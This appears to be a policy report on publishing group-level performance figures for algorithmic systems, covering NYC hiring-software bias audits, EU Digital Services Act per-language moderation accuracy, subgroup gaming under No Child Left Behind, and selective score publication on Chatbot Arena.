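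Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other federal and state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact rules. State law matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Building a separate model for a few states would be awkward, so a national lender may keep testing one model for the whole country.

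Intentional discrimination also remains illegal under the federal credit law, and test results by group can help show it. If a lender knew that an input hurt Black applicants and added little accuracy, a court might ask why the lender kept it. That gives honest lenders a reason to test, but it may also make cautious lenders reluctant to create a record. The new rule could discourage them further, because it forbids using neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for race with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A lender might worry that this covers choosing a model because it approves more Black applicants.

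Some group testing pays for itself, because a lender whose model overestimates how often Hispanic borrowers default turns away good customers. Upstart already checks for this kind of error. But this commercial reason would not lead a lender to choose Model 2, which narrowed the gap at some expected cost to the banks and investors. Liability gave lenders a reason to consider such a model, but that reason is now weaker in much of the country.

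One anonymous commenter told the Bureau that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because state and private claims would remain. But the two testing companies in the first lawsuit say lenders have already reduced or ended work with them. The companies' evidence is not neutral, because they had to show harm in order to sue, but it is an early sign that some lenders tested mainly because of the federal rule. Most chatbot answers have nothing to do with credit, housing or jobs, so chatbot developers never had that legal reason to test by group.

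## Published bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires some employers to publish bias audit results by sex and race for certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits measure how often software favours applicants from each group, not alignment quality. The law is still an early test of what firms do when they must publish group results for AI but the law sets no pass mark.

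### What employers must publish

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

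An employer that uses hiring software covered by New York City's bias audit law must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

If the software selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share selected from each group. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The summary must give the rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Asian women.

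The median is a poor cutoff because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 51% of group A and 48% of group B score above the median. The impact ratio is then 0.94. But if the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who make up 12% of group A and 6% of group B, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.5.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city adopted this rule because results for tiny groups are unreliable, but the cutoff is based on a group's share of the data instead of its size. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is enough people to estimate a selection rate of 50% to within about 2 percentage points. In a dataset of 500, the auditor would have to report on a group of ten, whose rate could easily be off by 30 points. *Null Compliance* found that employers omitted 20%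 of impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. A minimum number of people would be a better cutoff, for chatbots as well as for hiring tools.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

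The researchers could not say whether the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. Suppose two employers use the same scoring tool. One gives the score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, while the other reverses the weights. Only the first has to publish an audit, but outsiders cannot see the weights. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

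An employer with no posted audit may have no hiring software, have software that it considers exempt, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many break the law because they don't know how many it covers.

A larger search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), also found audits for few companies, about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. That software often, but not always, includes automated scoring, so these figures still do not give a rate of violations.

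*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Scope would be easier to settle for a public chatbot, since its developer would find it hard to deny having one. But a company that builds a model into another product could call the model a minor feature, and a developer could choose which languages it "supports" unless the list were based on its user figures.

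### The motive to withhold a bad result

Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool with a poor impact ratio, but the published ratio could help applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. An employer may therefore find it safer to break the city's law than to publish the ratio.

Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.7 would raise an employer's chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by 5 percentage points, an expected cost of $250,000. If the city counted one violation a day, the maximum penalty for withholding the audit would be $547,500 a year. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of that penalty were above about 46%. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to lose by publishing, so published audits will tend to be the favourable ones.

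The early evidence fits this reasoning. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students began their search. The researchers do not know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

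But firms do publish some poor results. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024, and found that 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the earlier finding, because the 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, or about 30 per report. If nine low ratios were scattered among them at random, about half the reports would be expected to contain at least one.

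Chance also produces some low ratios. If a tool gives every applicant a 10% chance of selection, a group of 100 applicants will have a ratio below 0.8 about a fifth of the time, even when the reference group's rate is known exactly. A cautious employer with a fair tool therefore has some reason to withhold its audit too.

Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and requiring the agency to publish all audits in one place. That would make it harder to quietly discard a bad result. Another option is a safe harbour, a promise that regulators or courts will not use published results against the firm. It would remove much of the motive to withhold results, but it could also deprive people with a genuine discrimination claim of their best evidence. A chatbot developer would usually face less legal risk from publishing,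 but bad results could still damage its reputation.

### What the posted audits leave out

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked this information for some of the people the software assessed. In several audits, the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

The researchers calculated how much the missing people could matter. If $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants were selected and $x$ applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

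$$\frac{s}{n + x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s + x}{n + x}$$

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if everyone with missing demographic data belongs to the group and the software rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, and another 100 people did not state their race. The reported impact ratio is 0.9, but the limits on the selection rate for Black applicants are 30% and 63%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

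With these limits, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the people with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, about 17 of the 100 people would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.83. An auditor could narrow the range further by reporting how many of the people with missing information the tool selected, but the law does not require this.

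The law allows audits to use artificial test data instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores don't systematically favour any group, so the audit would look fair however the tool treated real applicants.

Real data can also be uninformative, because employers that use the same tool may pool their results. An employer can post an audit with little or no data about its own applicants, even if its cutoff is much stricter than other employers' cutoffs. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model could similarly publish the developer's test results,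 although the company's own instructions to the model may change its answers.

Auditors also calculated the impact ratio in different ways, even though the regulation gives a short definition of it. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the reference is the most favoured group. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 42% of a third. The third group's ratio should be 42/60, or 0.70, but an auditor who used the second group as the reference would report 0.84.

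Comparing one year with the next was even harder. The researchers found matching 2024 audits for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one, and some new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Without the tool's version number, a reader could not tell whether a better ratio came from better software or from different applicants. Chatbot developers change their models more often, so reports on those models would need to name the exact version, and old results would need to stay available.

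These failures come mostly from how the city wrote the rules, and several would be easy to fix. Group results may still be useful, but these failures prevent anyone from using the posted audits to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's main benefit may come from making employers measure what their tools do. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though its applicants may now face human reviewers whose decisions nobody audits.

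### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

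The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The Comptroller's result therefore shows that the department missed faults in posted audits, but not how many employers failed to post a required audit.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers and received only two about hiring tools in the period under review, Hoodline (2026) reported. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, and those who did had trouble complaining. DLA Piper reports that 75% of test calls by the Comptroller's staff to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

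The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to handle complaints better, monitor the yearly audits and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators itself, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

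Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who has run the department since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given the department more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, and a bill introduced after the Comptroller's audit would create an office to handle complaints about AI.

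More staff will help most if they check employers that have posted nothing. A regulator of language models would have an easier task, because there are far fewer developers than employers.

### The objection to counting by group

Some people think the government should not require group figures at all. On 21 July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, voted 2–1 to propose ending the demographic reports it collects from employers. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to report how many workers of each sex and each race they have in each of ten broad job categories.

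The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that these counts encourage employers to make decisions by race or sex. An employer that has to report how few Black managers it has may favour Black candidates to raise the number, which is illegal discrimination. Lucas said before the vote that the reports "may promote racial stereotyping at work" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

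The EEOC calls the reports "potentially unconstitutional" and unnecessary for enforcement, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). It estimates that its data collection costs employers almost $275 million a year, according to Parsons Behle's *EEOC Continues to Hate on Past EEOC* (2026).

Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups reply that the agency needs the counts to uncover patterns of discrimination. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and unequal treatment often becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions by group. The agency has used the reports to set priorities and inform some of its investigations. Without them, it could still ask an employer for the same information after a complaint. That would cost less, but it would not help the agency find employers that nobody has complained about.

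Lucas's argument is stronger against workforce counts than against the selection rates in Local Law 144. The table compares two imaginary firms that each receive 1,000 applications and hire 50 people.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Women who applied | 100 | 400 |
| Women hired | 5 | 10 |
| Women's share of all hires | 10% | 20% |
| Share of female applicants hired | 5% | 2.5% |
| Share of male applicants hired | 5% | 6.7% |
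| Impact ratio for women | 1.0 | 0.38 |

Firm A hired men and women at the same rate, but a count of the people hired makes it look worse than Firm B and might lead it to favour women. Firm B looks worse when selection rates are compared, though its applicants may have had different qualifications.

The objection is weaker against reporting a chatbot's results by language. An employer with one vacancy can favour one candidate only by rejecting another, but a developer can usually improve its chatbot's Khmer answers without taking anything away from English speakers. The objection is stronger against reporting by race, because a developer might try to raise a group's score by guessing users' race and answering them differently, though a rule could forbid this.

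The vote did not change employers' duties. The EEOC published the proposal on 23 July 2026 and opened a 30-day comment period, and employers should assume that they must keep filing until it adopts a final rule, according to Employment Law Worldview (2026). State and local reporting laws, including Local Law 144, would stay in force. But the city's law takes its list of races and sexes from the federal form, so if the EEOC drops the form, the city may have to write its own list.

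## Content moderation accuracy by language under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Alignment quality here means how often the software removes the right posts and how many it misses. The DSA's scope is clearer than that of New York City's law on hiring software.

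This is a close precedent for language models because it covers AI systems' errors in each language and applies to companies such as Google and Meta that also build chatbots.

### What platforms must report

Article 15(1)(e) of the Act requires online services, apart from small firms, to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language. They must also report the number and qualifications of their human moderators for each language. They publish all this every six months.

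At first each platform chose its own format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with a common template, which platforms first used for the second half of 2025. It asks for three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all the system's decisions that were correct.
- Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed.

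Under the instructions, a German video with English subtitles counts as German if its speech breaks a rule. An offending image without words doesn't count towards any language. A moderator counts towards every language they speak at upper-intermediate level or better. Platforms must keep each report online for five years and mark any corrected version, so that old results are not overwritten as they were in New York.

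The template also encourages platforms to describe, where possible, how error rates vary between "demographic categories". The EU therefore already has voluntary reporting by demographic category as well as compulsory reporting by language.

### Why precision is not enough

Suppose people publish 1,000 harmful posts in some language. The system removes 100 of them, along with 10 harmless posts. Then

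$$\text{precision} = \frac{100}{110} = 91\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{100}{1{,}000} = 10\%$$

A platform can find the precision by checking the 110 removed posts, but it can't learn about the 900 harmful posts still online that way. To estimate recall, someone has to look for harmful posts among those the system left up.

Accuracy is even less informative. If there are 100,000 posts in all, the system makes 910 mistakes and is 99.1% accurate, but a system that removed nothing would be 99.0% accurate. For this reason Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should read "accuracy" in the Act as precision and recall. They tie each measure to a legal right, since wrongful removals interfere with freedom of expression and missed hate speech leaves people exposed to discrimination.

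Measuring recall takes a lot of reviewing because harmful posts are rare. The obvious method is to read a random sample of all posts, pick out the harmful ones and count how many the system removed. Estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 harmful posts. If 2 posts in 1,000 are harmful, a rate similar to those Facebook has published for hate speech, reviewers must read about 70,000 posts to find that many. For 24 languages, they must read about 1.7 million.

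Wei and colleagues show in simulations that a platform can make its estimate from far fewer posts. It sorts posts by classifier score, reads a larger share of the suspicious ones, and weights the results to represent all posts. The size of the reduction depends on the classifier. If the classifier handles a language badly, many harmful posts in that language will have low scores, so the estimates will be least precise for the languages where a regulator most needs them.

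### What eight platforms reported

The first reports in the common format were due at the end of February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight large social media platforms. Only four gave accuracy by language, and only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, covered all 24 languages. The table shows each platform's overall figures for users' posts. The last column gives an estimate, explained below, of how many posts in the platform's test broke the rules.

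| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rule-breaking share of test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
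| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| YouTube | By country | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |

Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn, which they describe elsewhere as reporting by country.

YouTube's figures look like an extreme version of the example above. Taken literally, they mean its software was right 98.9% of the time but missed 9,985 of every 10,000 rule-breaking posts. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. The gap may exist because YouTube measured the two differently, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the figures are comparable.

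Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts, so it used country as a substitute. Country is a poor substitute because a single figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, and German speakers are also spread across several other countries' figures. Pinterest gave no breakdown, possibly because it consists mostly of images.

Even a complete report would leave out many Europeans. According to a College of Europe policy brief, the duty is based on official languages and so misses other widely used ones, including Arabic. Three guard models in the eleven-language moderation test performed particularly poorly in Arabic.

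### Which posts did they test?

The template requires each platform to explain its method, but not to use a particular set of posts. The three published figures give some idea of which posts a platform used. Write $A$ for accuracy, $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, and let $\pi$ be the share of test posts that broke the rules. For each rule-breaking post, the system makes on average $1-R$ misses and $R(1-P)/P$ wrongful removals, so its overall error rate is

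$$1 - A = \pi\left[(1-R) + \frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right]$$

For TikTok, this gives $\pi = 0.082/(0.062 + 0.023)$, or about 96%. Nearly all the posts in its test broke the rules, which could not happen in a random sample of what people post. TikTok probably tested posts that its software or its users had already flagged. Its recall would then exclude every harmful post that neither had flagged.

The formula gives 145% for Snapchat, so Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. The other estimates are also rough, because a platform may have averaged the results of several classifiers.

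Of the four platforms with recall above 90%, three seem to have tested mostly rule-breaking posts, and the fourth, Snapchat, gave inconsistent figures. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which reported the lowest recall, seem to have tested samples much closer to ordinary posts. Ranking the platforms by recall might therefore penalise those with the most realistic tests. A chatbot developer could similarly raise its published safety scores by choosing test questions that its filter already recognises, unless a rule specified how to draw the sample.

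### Moderator numbers and other inconsistencies

Moderator counts are no easier to compare. Meta reported that all its moderators are proficient in English, but only 4% work exclusively in it. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle posts from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Trujillo and colleagues treat that as a mistake, but part-time staff might explain it, since the template counts the total in full-time equivalents and it is unclear whether the count for each language uses the same unit.

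A headcount of moderators also measures effort. Fifty Polish-speaking moderators may be plenty for one platform and far too few for another, depending on how much people post in Polish and how much of the moderation is automated.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' posts for breaking its terms, but the database held about 170,000. X reported 388,095 actions following notices of illegal content, but attributed none of its decisions in the database to such notices. Facebook and Instagram reported a lot of fully automated moderation, but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. The figures don't show which source is right, or whether the platforms counted different things in each.

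The researchers then rated each platform's reports on formatting, consistency and completeness, and its database records on timeliness, consistency and completeness. On a three-level scale from inadequate to adequate, no platform was adequate on every criterion. The researchers deliberately did not combine the ratings. The problems differ in severity, since an analyst can correct a wrong language code in an afternoon but cannot reconstruct a missing figure for Latvian.

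Some of these faults are easy to fix. TikTok used country codes for seven languages, such as "ie" for Irish instead of "ga", and software could reject such a file before publication. The researchers recommend checks of this kind, along with clearer definitions of terms such as "solely automated". The common format did make the faults visible. It allowed large-scale comparisons between the reports and the database, as the European Commission had said it would in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

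### How outsiders could check recall

A platform's own records can sometimes show that its recall is lower than it says. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, start from posts that the system left up and the platform later removed because a user reported them. If the rules and the evidence were the same both times, each of these posts is a miss that the platform has admitted. With $T$ correct removals and $C$ admitted misses,

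$$\text{recall} \leq \frac{T}{T + (1-\delta)C}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest share of the admitted misses that might not be real ones.

The system in the earlier example removed 110 posts and missed 900 harmful ones. If users report 300 of the 900 and the platform takes them down, recall can be at most $110/(110+300)$, or 27%, because no more than 110 of the system's removals were correct. If up to a fifth of the 300 were not real misses, the limit rises to 31%. Either limit would rule out a published recall of 90% without anyone having to read a sample of posts.

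The calculation works even if user reports are not a representative sample of harmful posts, because a missing report can only loosen the limit. However, $T$ must cover every route by which the platform removes such posts. If a second classifier removed another 500 and the platform left them out of $T$, the limit would be too low.

The method has a serious weakness for comparing languages because its results depend on how many missed posts users report. Suppose the system does equally badly in another language, but its speakers report only 5 of the 900 missed posts. The limit is then $110/115$, or 96%, so the method could not disprove a claim of 90%. Those speakers might not know how to report a post, or might have given up trying. Agarwal and colleagues say that their method gives less protection to groups who complain less, and that nobody should present its results as evidence of fairness.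 The method can expose a false claim about one language, but a regulator who wanted to compare Danish with Maltese would still need samples of the posts left online in both.

They also want platforms to commit to a target in advance, because the Act only requires them to report what happened. If the limit contradicts a published recall figure, something is wrong with the measurement. If it contradicts a target fixed beforehand for the same posts, the platform has missed its target. For each language, type of harm and period, they would have platforms publish:

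- the target, and the date on which they set it
- the number of automated removals and of admitted misses
- the source of each accuracy figure, whether a sample, the record of complaints or mere assertion.

The source of an accuracy figure matters because the Act doesn't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of removals that no appeal overturned, and raise its score by granting fewer appeals. Platforms have a considerable incentive to do this, because they reversed around 30% of the about 165 million moderation decisions that users contested in two years, according to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues.

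The obvious drawback of a target is that a cautious firm will set it very low. The paper suggests requiring platforms to publish the target they use internally. It also concedes that setting a separate target for every language and type of harm would be a lot of work, and proposes limiting the duty to cases with enough posts for the check to be informative. That would exempt many small languages. All three authors work at Meta, which has to file these reports. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method on real records.

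### What the auditors found

The Act requires each very large platform to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first 19 audit reports, published in 2024. X failed on Article 15(1), partly because it left out error rates for its automated systems. The fashion retailer Zalando failed because its published numbers did not match its internal data. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems that produced its figures, so its auditor could not reach a conclusion.

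Auditors also checked Article 42(2), which covers both accuracy by language and moderators by language. Of the 17 platforms they assessed, X and Booking.com failed and five complied only in part. The auditors again could not verify LinkedIn's compliance. Pinterest passed, although its report for late 2025 gave no accuracy figures by language. The audit covered an earlier period, before the common template, so the auditors may have interpreted the duty more loosely.

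Passing an audit is limited evidence, because platforms choose and pay their auditors, who in most cases relied heavily on the platforms' own documents. Few auditors systematically compared the reports with the public database. Some also judged platforms against benchmarks the platforms had set, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

X replaced its first DSA auditor, FTI Consulting, after a relatively critical report, while most other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X failed nine requirements in the first audit and none in the second. It may have fixed the problems in between, or the new auditor may have been more lenient. If regulators required audits of language models' results for each population group, they could avoid this doubt by appointing the auditors themselves.

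### Did reporting improve moderation?

Reporting itself has improved. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative opinions on Article 42(2) fell from 31% in the first year to 14% in the second. KPMG seems to have classified the first-year opinions more strictly than Zornetta did. It also sells these audits, but its finding is not especially favorable to the platforms. Only nine of the 21 platforms audited on this duty in the second year passed without comment, and some still had not published accuracy by language.

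These audit opinions don't show whether a platform hired more Estonian speakers or retrained its software on Greek. A platform could turn a negative opinion into a positive one by reporting a figure for each of the EU's 24 official languages, even if the figures were terrible. The Act sets no minimum for recall, so auditors don't have to fail a platform for low recall.

Pressure would have to come from elsewhere in the Act. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the serious risks that their services create, and the Commission could treat very low recall in one language as evidence that a platform had not done so. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations. The requests dealt mainly with risk assessments, recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of children. In December 2025 the Commission fined X because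 its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data, so a fine for missing language figures could be a credible threat.

The moderator counts offer the most direct test of whether publication changes what platforms do. Platforms have published them since 2023, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) describes, but in the common format only since the second half of 2025. The next reports in that format were due by the end of August 2026. An analyst could now check whether a platform added moderators faster in languages where it had reported few moderators or low recall than in other languages. The analyst would first have to find out what Meta's and YouTube's counts mean before including those platforms.

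## How reported figures are gamed: school results and chatbot leaderboards

Gaming a figure means raising it without improving what it is supposed to measure. Platforms in the EU could do this by choosing which posts to test, but they have reported in a common format for less than a year. American schools and chatbot developers have longer records. Schools have faced consequences for the test results of separate pupil groups since the early 2000s, and developers have competed on a public leaderboard since 2023.

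### Schools that could leave groups out

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, gave schools annual targets for the share of pupils who passed tests in reading and maths. A school had to meet the targets overall, for each major racial or ethnic group, and for pupils who were poor, pupils who had a disability and pupils who spoke limited English. If one group fell short, the whole school failed. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced increasingly serious consequences if they failed for two years or more.

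A very small group can miss a target by chance, and its published results can reveal individual pupils' scores. Each state therefore set a minimum group size, subject to federal approval. The minimums ranged from 5 to 75 pupils, according to Education Week (2006). Louisiana counted groups of ten or more. California counted groups of 100 or more, and groups of 50 to 99 if they made up at least 15% of the pupils tested. A group that was too small was treated as having met its target, according to NCEO, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. NWEA's *Accountability Illusion* (2014) compared a sample of schools under different states' rules and called the minimum size critical to whether a group's results would hurt a school.

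In 2006 the Associated Press estimated that 1.9 million pupils' scores were not counted in the results for their racial group. *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded* (Olson and Jacobson, 2006) reports that this affected fewer than 2% of white pupils, compared with roughly 10% of Black and Hispanic pupils, more than a third of Asian pupils and nearly half of American Indian pupils. Any minimum group size will mostly exclude minorities, but nearly two dozen states had also won permission to exclude more scores.

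The estimate covers only race, so a Hispanic pupil who wasn't counted in a racial group could still have counted as an English learner. About 93% of pupils counted in a racial group. Most schools also had to publish the results of groups too small to count towards the target. FairTest's *Are Students Not Counted?* called the controversy fake and argued that small groups make schools fail by chance.

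Some schools changed which pupils belonged to a group. *Schools reclassify students, pass test under federal law*, a Sacramento Bee investigation (Rosenhall and Reese, 2008), describes a California middle school with exactly 100 Black pupils, whose maths scores were too low for the school to pass. The principal found four whose enrolment papers listed either no race or mixed race, and staff moved them to other groups with their parents' permission. With 96 Black pupils, the group no longer counted and the school passed.

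Over two years, 80 of about 6,000 schools went from failing to passing after correcting pupils' records. Eleven did it by making a group too small to count, and 50 by reclassifying English learners. At one school, adding one high-scoring boy to the Latino group raised the group's pass rate from 24.1% to 25.4%, above the target of 24.4%. Another 33 schools went from passing to failing after their corrections, so many of the changes were probably honest. But a failing school had more reason than a passing one to look for errors, and the state did not verify the changes.

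The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 kept the requirement to report results by group, and still let states choose how many pupils a group must have before a school is accountable for that group's results. By 2018, 14 states had set the minimum at ten pupils or fewer, 28 at 11 to 25, and eight at 30, according to All4Ed's *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018). When Ohio lowered its minimum from 30 to 15, the number of schools accountable for Latino pupils rose from 436 to 902.

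All4Ed, an advocacy group, wants every state to set the minimum group size at ten pupils or fewer, and cites a federal statistics report. Education Next objects that the report was about privacy when publishing results, not about consequences for schools, and that small groups make results volatile. In a group of ten, one pupil changes the pass rate by 10 percentage points. A rule on chatbots could set a low minimum group size for publishing a result and a higher one for penalising a firm over it.

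### Did counting a group help its pupils?

Researchers can also use the minimum size to estimate the effect of group accountability, because a group of 39 pupils should differ little from a group of 40. *School Accountability and the Dynamics of Human Capital Formation* (Gilraine, 2017) compared groups just below and just above North Carolina's minimum of 40. Pupils in groups large enough to count scored 0.05 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.03 higher in reading. The maths gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Other pupils' scores at the same schools did not change noticeably.

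Holding a school accountable for a group raised the group's scores by 0.18 standard deviations more if the school had also been accountable for it the year before. The estimates may be too low, because a pupil had to attend for about 140 of 180 school days to count, so schools near the minimum group size often did not know for months whether they were accountable for a group.

*Shining a Light or Fumbling in the Dark?* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2012), a study of 1.7 million North Carolina pupils, also found gains for minority and disadvantaged pupils, especially in the lowest-achieving schools. It found some harm to low and high achievers in maths. In California, however, *Does NCLB Improve the Achievement of Students With Disabilities?* found no effect on groups just above the minimum. Gilraine also cites a 2013 study by Sims, which concluded that the group rule lowered later achievement for all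 pupils.

The evidence supports a modest benefit in North Carolina, but it provides little information about the effect of publication alone. Schools usually had to publish results for groups both above and below the minimum size, so these comparisons mainly measure the effect of the consequences. A law that only required chatbot developers to publish figures might not produce the same gains.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

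Users of Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to train reward models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million head-to-head contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no such tests by academic labs.

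Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the site, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but publishing only the higher score would have moved the model above four others. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 20 points too high.

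Access to data was also unequal. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. To see how much the data helped, the researchers tuned three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On 500 Arena prompts, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On a general-knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data did not make them better overall.

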